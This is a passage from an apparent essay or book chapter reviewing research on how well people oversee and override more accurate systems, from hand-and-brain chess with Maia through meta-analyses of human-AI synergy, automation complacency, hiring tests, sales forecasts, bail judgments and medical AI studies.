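The experiments described so far had no human participants. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 21 chess club members, rated from 400 to 2200, with a 1500-rated Maia. They played hand-and-brain chess, except that the person chose before every move whether to be the hand or the brain. Each team played one full game against a computer opponent rated about the same as the person.

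The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, scoring 71% of the possible points. This is weak evidence about teamwork, because a player rated 400 had a partner far stronger than the opponent. The players also had White in every game, and nobody played a comparison game alone.

The experiment also doesn't show whether Maia is a better partner than a stronger engine. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, an account of an earlier stage with eight players, Yang explains that the team chose Maia because it makes human-like mistakes. He expected that people partnered with Stockfish would let it be the brain almost every time. That may well be the right choice, and it would be worth testing whether people make it and how well they then play.

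The players used both roles about equally and switched on 405 of 1,167 moves. Moves after a switch were worse, losing an average of 79 hundredths of a pawn compared with 60 when the player kept the same role. Switching may be distracting, since the player has to think about both the position and what Maia would do in each role. Or players may switch when they are already unsure what to play. The researchers did not find that positions before a switch were significantly more critical, but their measure of how critical a position is doesn't account for what a particular player finds difficult.

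In interviews, many players said they took the hand role when they had too many options and wanted Maia to narrow them down, and the brain role when they were afraid of a blunder. They had not been told how strong Maia was and had to guess from its moves. One player lost a knight early and spent the rest of the game trying to limit what Maia could do. Another became convinced it was playing badly on purpose. A third admitted having no time to judge Maia's moves, and kept relying on it because it "might see something longer than I did".

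## How well do people judge when to follow a more accurate system?

The chess club members who played with Maia had to guess how far to trust it, and some guessed badly. In many experiments outside chess, people get advice from a system of known accuracy. When the system is better at the task than they are, people usually score lower than if they had accepted all of its advice.

### The average of 106 experiments

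Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of such experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis. They started with 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept those that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and both together. This left 74 papers with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, on tasks as different as classifying images and writing code.

To put these tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores. Average augmentation was +0.64. If scores are normally distributed, this means that a random person with the AI would outscore a random person without it about 67% of the time. Average synergy was negative, but it varied with the task and with who was better alone:

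| Experiments | Average synergy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When the AI alone outperformed people alone, anyone who accepted all of its answers would have had a synergy of zero. Participants averaged −0.54, so using their own judgement made their results about half a standard deviation worse. They still did much better than people without the AI, by 0.74, which puts them very roughly 60% of the way from unaided human performance to the AI's.

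People made the AI's results worse in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, but they improved them in a matching experiment with photographs of birds. The interface was the same, and the AI was again right 73% of the time. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's advice. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference came from how people used its advice. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

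Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but in a bird identification task, someone who recognises the bird may not need to judge whether the AI is right.

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as text or a picture. The average gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think results are better in creation tasks because these tasks contain separate parts, some suited to people and others to the AI. Choosing a chess move is a decision task, and so is accepting or rejecting almost any recommendation.

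### What the average can't tell you

About 98% of the variation in synergy between these comparisons comes from real differences between them rather than from chance in sampling participants. The average of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers happened to choose, and it is a poor guide to any particular job.

The definition of synergy also lowers the average slightly. Researchers compare the combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and when person and AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. Luck matters more when there are few cases, and some experiments used as few as 15 different ones. But this effect can't explain a loss of half a standard deviation when the AI was clearly better, and it makes the gain where people were better more impressive.

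More seriously, most of the experiments count all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very costly errors may be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis did not use generative AI. The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI, and AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, average augmentation was +0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, and their average synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the 8 outliers among the 54 experiments, average synergy was −0.20.

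So the loss did not disappear when the AI became more general. It is unclear whether the loss has grown, because the two analyses cover almost entirely different tasks. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many participants will have used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

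More than 90% of the comparisons had no measurement of the AI alone, so they can't show whether people improved on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, has the same problem. It counts 121 of 140 evaluations as positive, but the comparison is with people working without AI, and some of the evaluations measured speed or whether users liked the system. When researchers do measure the AI alone, the results are often less favorable. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) discusses earlier experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. People with an AI's help did not surpass the AI's own accuracy in any of them.

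### Few participants found out whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and was never told the correct answers. Only 10 papers included a condition in which participants were told the answers.

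Average synergy was +0.12 in comparisons with such feedback and −0.17 in those without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak. The evidence for a difference was stronger where the AI also explained its answers, and synergy in those comparisons was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But the +0.30 figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48.

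None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The ones with feedback may have used easier tasks or more suitable AIs, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies one at a time. In three experiments for which they had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from.

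This criticism seems right about the experiments, but real controllers won't necessarily do better, because many of them also get little feedback. A correspondence chess player who rejects an engine's move and draws the game two years later will probably never know whether the rejected move would have won.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Following a system when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Engineers and psychologists studied both long before current AI, mostly in factories and cockpits. Parasuraman and Riley called them misuse and disuse in 1997. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of over-reliance. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground.

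The crew may not be to blame for failing to pay attention. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that such jobs require something people can't do. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

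Bainbridge also pointed out that a factory installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it is doing the job well. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no good basis for rejecting one.

That is a fair description of a controller who has only the system's output and their own weaker opinion of what it should have been, but it is too strong as a general rule. A club player can verify a forced checkmate without being able to find it, and anyone can see a broken leg.

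The job also gets harder over time. People who no longer do a task lose their skill at it, so they correct fewer of the system's errors. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. Tan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, in which automation becomes less reliable without any signal and operators have to infer the change from scattered errors while they work.

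Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor an automatic system in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the system checked the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They were also supposed to notice any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

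When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the faults efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. So they were able to see the faults, but stopped looking when they had other tasks and the system seemed steady. Someone overseeing one chess engine with days per move is in a much better position than someone overseeing ten systems at once.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent when using automation, and that simple practice doesn't prevent this. The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. People with this bias miss problems that the aid doesn't report and follow its advice when it is wrong. According to the review, automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and training and instructions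 don't prevent it.

### Why rare errors are so hard to catch

Rare errors would be hard to catch even for a controller whose attention never lapsed. Suppose a controller feels some doubt about every output, and its doubt is on average 1.5 standard deviations stronger when the output is wrong. This is a fairly good instinct, because given one right and one wrong output, the controller would feel more doubt about the wrong one 86% of the time.

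The controller must still decide how much doubt justifies an override. With equal stakes, the output has to be more likely wrong than right, so the rarer the errors, the stronger the doubt has to be. If doubt is normally distributed and every override of a wrong output repairs it, the best rule for overriding gives these results in a thousand decisions:

| System's error rate | Gain from a repair, compared with the loss from a mistaken override | Errors caught | Right outputs overridden |
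|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | equal | 86 of 200 | 38 of 800 |
| 2% | equal | fewer than 1 of 20 | fewer than 1 of 980 |
| 2% | ten times as large | 8 of 20 | 34 of 980 |

The controller's instinct is equally good in all three cases. When the system is wrong 20% of the time, the controller should act on its instinct fairly often, and it catches 43% of the errors by doing so. When the system is wrong 2% of the time, almost every strong doubt is a false alarm, so the controller should let about 97% of the errors through.

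So a person who misses most of a good system's errors may be relying on it as much as they should, rather than being complacent. But if errors are very harmful, the same person should override the system much more often, even though most of the overrides will be mistaken (about four out of five in the last case in the table). An organisation that judges its controllers by how often their overrides are right will therefore discourage them from catching the most harmful errors.

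### Rejecting good advice

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where management had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common reason for under-reliance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit warnings, describes how a high rate of false alarms can lead people to ignore a warning system altogether. When the danger is rare, even an accurate system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a real hazard occurs in one case out of a thousand, and the system detects 99% of hazards but also gives an alarm in 1% of the safe cases. It will give about ten false alarms for every real one. An operator who ignores the alarms will usually be right, but will also ignore the warnings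 of real hazards.

People also reject algorithms that they have seen make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to those of a more accurate statistical model. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

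Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found almost the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then change their guess. Participants moved about 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and about 30% of the way when told the same advice came from other people.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make errors, while Logg's had only been told that the advice came from an algorithm. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the algorithm and themselves, while Logg's could mix the advice with their own guess. Logg and colleagues also compared an algorithm's advice with other people's advice, which most of us find easier to give up than our own opinion. When they let people choose between the algorithm's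 estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who were less accurate because they discounted the advice.

There may be little contradiction, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still give it too little weight. The mixing formula gave a weight of 90% to a system whose errors were independent of the controller's and a third as large. Logg's participants gave the algorithm half that weight.

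Chess players who use engines have mostly seen the engine win, so algorithm aversion is probably a smaller problem for them than for someone using a new system at work. But the aversion result is worrying for systems that are very good and occasionally make a mistake that looks stupid to a person, because one such mistake can reduce people's trust more than it should.

### Showing confidence and counterarguments

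In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence had no significant effect on synergy, although it might seem to help people tell when the AI is wrong. One possible reason is that when a system is much better than its controller, its confidence rarely drops below the controller's own accuracy. Suppose the AI gives 70% confidence in an answer to a yes-or-no question, and a person working alone would be right on 60% of such questions. The low figure may tempt the person to step in, but they should still follow the AI unless they know something specific about this case.

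In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried showing people both sides of the argument. They gave 192 participants difficult questions with two possible answers. The language model GPT-4 was right on 75% of these questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. All participants could question the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

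Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a drop in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain three times as large on its wrong answers. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same drop would cancel a gain 49 times as large. An intervention that makes people more sceptical in general therefore becomes less useful as the system improves, even if it works as intended.

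In a second experiment, participants checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching online, some with the model's guidance. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, including the wrong ones. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on people to look things up, because checking can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues had found that people talking to a language model answered questions better than either alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model, though people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so the longer conversations may not be the cause. The result fits a simple explanation of the original success, that people answered the questions they already knew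 and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, which is less often the case with newer models. The GPT-4 version that Recchia and colleagues used dates from June 2023 and was already old when they published.

### Deciding first

Another way to stop people from copying a system's answer is to make them decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

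Deciding before seeing the system's answer can also replace over-reliance with under-reliance. In the gastrointestinal bleeding study, most of the harm came from clinicians sticking to a wrong first answer. A controller much weaker than the system will often start with a wrong answer, and so will have many chances to make the same mistake.

Checking a computer's advice also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

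### Training with feedback

Berger's reanalysis suggests that people rely on AI more sensibly when they learn the right answer after each case, while Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice does not eliminate complacency. Both can be true, because people learn from feedback only about errors that happen during training.

The experiments Berger and colleagues looked at had a median of 30 cases. Over 30 cases, an AI that is wrong 27% of the time makes about eight errors, which may be enough for people to notice a pattern. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 55% of the people who use it for 30 cases see no errors, and they mainly learn that it is always right. They would need about 500 cases to see ten errors.

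A trainer can collect the system's known errors and show people more of them than they would normally meet. Bainbridge recommended simulators for much the same reason, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely practise. But trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, and people who practise with frequent errors may later expect too many. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate during real work, because the operators would stop trusting it.

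### Restricting what people can change

Designers can also leave less to the person's judgement. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second model that withholds an AI's prediction when it is likely to be poor, and reports that this can improve the joint performance of people and AI. The person no longer has to recognise those bad predictions, but somebody has to build an auditor that can, and this will get harder as the first system improves.

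Dietvorst and colleagues found that they could reduce the aversion to algorithms they had discovered by letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked people to predict how high school students would rank on a mathematics test, with the help of a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, 76% did, and their predictions were better as a result. In a later experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to two points worked about as well as ten.

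A two-point limit on adjustments means no adjustment can make a forecast worse by more than two points. Allowing this small possible loss gets people to accept a model they would otherwise reject altogether. The limit is also close to what the mixing formula recommends for a much weaker controller.

The equivalent in chess would be to let the player choose any move that the engine scores within, say, five hundredths of a pawn of its first choice. If the engine's scores are about right, the player can do very little damage and can still aim for positions that suit the opponent or the tournament. But the limit would also prevent the player from fixing a serious mistake by the engine, such as Rybka's refusal to accept a draw against Nakamura.

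## What happens when professionals override more accurate predictions?

Most participants in the reliance experiments had little at stake and knew nothing special about the cases. Professionals often know things about a case that a prediction leaves out, so they may have better reasons to overrule it.

Meehl's 1954 book, the source of the broken-leg story, led psychologists to compare professionals with statistical formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of turning data about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the data over informally, perhaps with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses an equation or another fixed procedure.

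*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones, such as those made by a formula. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical prediction was substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were about equally good. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although an interview might be expected to give them useful information that the formula didn't include.

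In these comparisons, the person and the formula worked separately. Researchers have to study people at work to find out what happens when a professional sees a prediction and may overrule it. There, the decision often prevents anyone from observing how the alternative would have turned out. For example, a company never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Hiring managers and a test score

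*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

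The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, because the first weeks were paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. The test predicted length of stay only modestly. Among workers who had left, those who scored green had stayed 11% longer than those who scored yellow. Even so, workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

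In this study, a manager makes an exception by hiring someone while a better-rated applicant goes unhired. Managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. In a pool with the average mix of ratings and the average hiring rate, a manager who picked people at random would make about 32%. So the managers seem to have given the test fairly little weight.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were about 6% shorter. The test also lengthened stays less at locations with more exceptions. By the study's estimates, it lengthened them by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, by 45% where the rate was one standard deviation lower, and by 9% where it was one standard deviation higher.

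Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how most rejected applicants would have done, but managers hired some of them in a later month. Greens who had been passed over stayed about 4% longer in the job than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Choosing a yellow over a green may therefore have made little difference to how long the hire stayed, while choosing a red over either was usually a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because applicants who were hired later may differ from those who never were.

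The data don't include job offers either, so if a manager hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant turned the job down, it would look like an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but output per hour, available for about a quarter of the hires, showed no sign of this trade-off.

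The study found that managers who frequently overruled the test got worse results than those who overruled it less. Some managers may still have had useful private information but overruled the test too often. No company hired strictly by the test, so the study cannot show how well hiring by the test alone would have worked.

### Sales planners and a statistical forecast

Sales forecasting avoids the problem of hidden outcomes, because the company learns what it sold whether or not anybody changed the forecast. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected the statistical system's forecast, the planners' final forecast and the actual sales for about 66,000 cases from a drug company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer.

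The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which had far more forecasts to make, changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. The table gives the average error of the changed forecasts as a percentage of actual sales, excluding extreme values. The last column gives the error from using the previous period's sales as the forecast.

| Change by the planners | Number | System's error | Planners' error | Error from repeating last sales |
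|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

Planners' downward changes made the forecasts much more accurate, while their upward changes made them less accurate. At the manufacturers, all the changes together reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the average error across the same forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, say more than 20, but that seems to be the average for only the forecasts that were lowered.

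Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing, but part of it probably comes from the way they measured errors. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 250 is off by 150%, but a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, so upward mistakes count for more. The manufacturers' upward changes slightly reduced the median error, which extreme errors hardly affect, from 20.2% to 17.6%. Optimism still played a part, since 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of their downward ones. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%.

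The retailer's planners often raised a forecast to the level of stock that would keep the shop from running out. Their goal therefore differed from the system's, and the table makes their judgment look worse than it was. Nobody had written down what they were doing, and other managers could easily have mistaken the raised forecasts for predictions of sales.

The last column also matters, since a person can improve on a system just because the system is bad. The retailer's downward changes beat the system's forecasts, but repeating last week's sales would have beaten both. The manufacturers' downward changes are better evidence of human skill because they beat both alternatives by a wide margin. Even these results don't strictly establish synergy, since there are no forecasts by planners working without the system.

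### Which changes helped?

Large changes were in the right direction more often than small ones. When manufacturers raised a forecast by more than the median amount, sales turned out higher than the system had predicted 74% of the time. For smaller increases this was 55%, barely better than chance. When they lowered a forecast, sales turned out lower than the system had predicted 79% of the time for large reductions and 63% for small ones. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the published version of the study, also reports that larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

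Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners need courage to make a large change, and usually make one only when they have reliable information about something like a coming promotion. The statistical method used only past sales, so it could not take a new promotion into account. Many of the small changes seem to have expressed a general feeling that the forecast was slightly wrong, or a wish to be seen doing something. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and accept the later ones once they are tired. The drug company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 working hours.

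This complicates the case for letting people adjust a prediction only slightly, as Dietvorst and colleagues did. At these companies, a tight limit would have blocked most of the valuable changes while allowing the useless ones. A better rule might let planners make a change of any size if they name a specific event that isn't in the system's data. Of the companies Fildes and Goodwin surveyed, 69% said they recorded their reasons for changes, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

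### Judges and bail

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a recommendation based on a risk score. The court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Comparing only the released defendants would be misleading, because the judge chose whom to release.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses differences between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges therefore help estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. This method depends on assumptions about how to extrapolate, but it is much better than ignoring the people in jail.

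They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. There is some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to striking recent events. An average over all the judges would hide this minority, and an average over the hiring managers may hide a similar one.

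### Radiologists with and without an AI's predictions

Medicine has the most experiments on this question, and some measured the performance of the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians made the AI's results worse when it was more accurate than they were. A large experiment by economists helps to explain why.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past cases. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The AI alone was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists.

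Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful private information and knew how to use it. They had more trouble combining their own judgement with the AI's, because they gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent evidence although both were based on the same image. In the mixing formula from earlier, this means using the wrong weight and setting the correlation of errors to zero.

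Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist helped by the AI. That is reasonable for an AI of this kind, but the researchers had to use the judgement of other expert radiologists as the correct answer. An AI that noticed something all those experts had missed would be marked wrong, so this method would be less useful for testing a much better system.

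### Screening 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

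Screening with the AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, it had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

To calculate these percentages, the researchers counted the cancers that radiologists had missed and doctors then diagnosed before the next screening. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, a difference that could be due to chance. The count excludes missed cancers that grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening.

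The trial is good evidence of augmentation because it compares radiologists who had the AI with radiologists who didn't. It cannot show synergy because it had no group screened by the AI alone. With the same number of false alarms, the AI alone might have found 75% of the cancers, in which case the radiologists improved its results, or 85%, in which case they made them worse.

It may also matter that the AI set how many people looked at each image, which directed the radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI only gave radiologists a prediction for every case, and they had to decide for themselves how to use it.

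### Doctors with a chatbot

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight recent studies comparing doctors with language models. For only three of them does it give scores for doctors alone, the model alone and doctors with the model:

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors (Goh, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | +2 | −16 |
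| Treatment decisions, 92 doctors (Goh, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| Diagnosis, 20 doctors (McDuff, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | +7.3 | −7.4 |

The doctors did better with the AI in all three studies but never did as well as the AI alone. Their share of the possible gain ranged from about a tenth in the first study to nine tenths in the second. Both of these studies used GPT-4, so the strength of the model doesn't explain the difference. The choice of cases could explain a lot of it, because one study used only six written cases and the other only five.

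Overriding accounts for only part of the loss. A controller can also lose much of a system's ability by asking it the wrong question. In the first study, the doctors could consult GPT-4 as they wished, while the researchers wrote the instructions for the model working alone, so some doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%.

The written cases also remove one of a doctor's main advantages, private information about the patient. Everything relevant is in the text, so a doctor can't notice how a patient walks or remember the last visit. If private information is what makes overrides worthwhile, tests like these will underestimate what doctors can add in a clinic.

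### The missing group in Microsoft's study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask and which tests to order, and it revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. Another language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it.

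EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The mammography trial had no AI-only group. This study apparently had no group of doctors using AI, so although it shows that the system is much better than an individual doctor at these simulated cases, it doesn't measure augmentation or synergy. Microsoft's next planned study, at a hospital in Boston, will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones, so it may not measure them either.

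Judging by the scores, a doctor would find it hard to improve on the system. If the doctors' and the system's errors were independent, only the system would be right in about 53% of the difficult cases, and only the doctor in about 6%. When just one of them was right, it would be the system nine times out of ten. The doctor's odds would probably be worse in practice, because cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A doctor who overrode the system only in those 6% of cases would raise the score from 83% to 89%, but overriding it at every disagreement would lower the score to 36%.

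### How far is this from a chess engine?

Most of the tools in these studies were not much more accurate than the people using them. About a third of the radiologists were more accurate than their AI, and applicants rated green stayed only 11% longer than those rated yellow. By contrast, a chess player rated 2,000 points below an engine has an expected score of about one point in 100,000 games under the Elo formula. Professionals got worse results by overriding tools that left plenty of errors to correct, so people who overrode a chess engine as freely would do even worse.

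MAI-DxO is closer to a chess engine in that its lead over doctors is large. But it still gets about one in six difficult cases wrong, so a doctor with relevant information that the system lacks would have far more chances to help than a chess player does. Diagnostic systems and sales forecasts are also more likely than chess engines to lack the most important fact about a case.

A chess player with an idea for a move can have the engine score it before playing it. People using the test scores and sales forecasts had no such check. A planner who knew about a promotion had to guess how much it would add to sales, because the statistical system couldn't account for it.

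## Can the controller understand why the narrow system chose as it did?

A chess engine gives a move a score but no reason for it. Knowing the reason would help a player decide when to override the engine. If the engine preferred a move only because it wins a pawn, a player who could see that the extra pawn was useless would have grounds to choose a different move.

An explanation can be easy to follow but false, or true but unrelated to how the engine chose its move. Suppose a commentator explains that Stockfish castles in the Berlin Defence to bring the king to safety. Any club player can understand this, and it is correct about the position. But Stockfish chose castling because it got the highest score, and the king's safety may have contributed little to that score. Nobody knows whether the explanation is faithful to the computation. That may not matter to someone who only wants to learn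 chess, but it should matter to a controller who wants to predict where the engine will go wrong, because an unfaithful explanation is a poor guide to what the engine will do in other positions.

Researchers have rarely checked whether explanations are correct or faithful. Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed chess research since 2023 and counted 84 studies, treating different versions of the same study as one. Of these, 63 deal with choosing a move and nine with explaining one. Only six evaluate whether explanations are correct or useful, and only five evaluate whether they are faithful.

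### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a move.

This may work less well near the point where a network selects its move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers, or stages of processing, encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use ideas that people don't have, or may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read.

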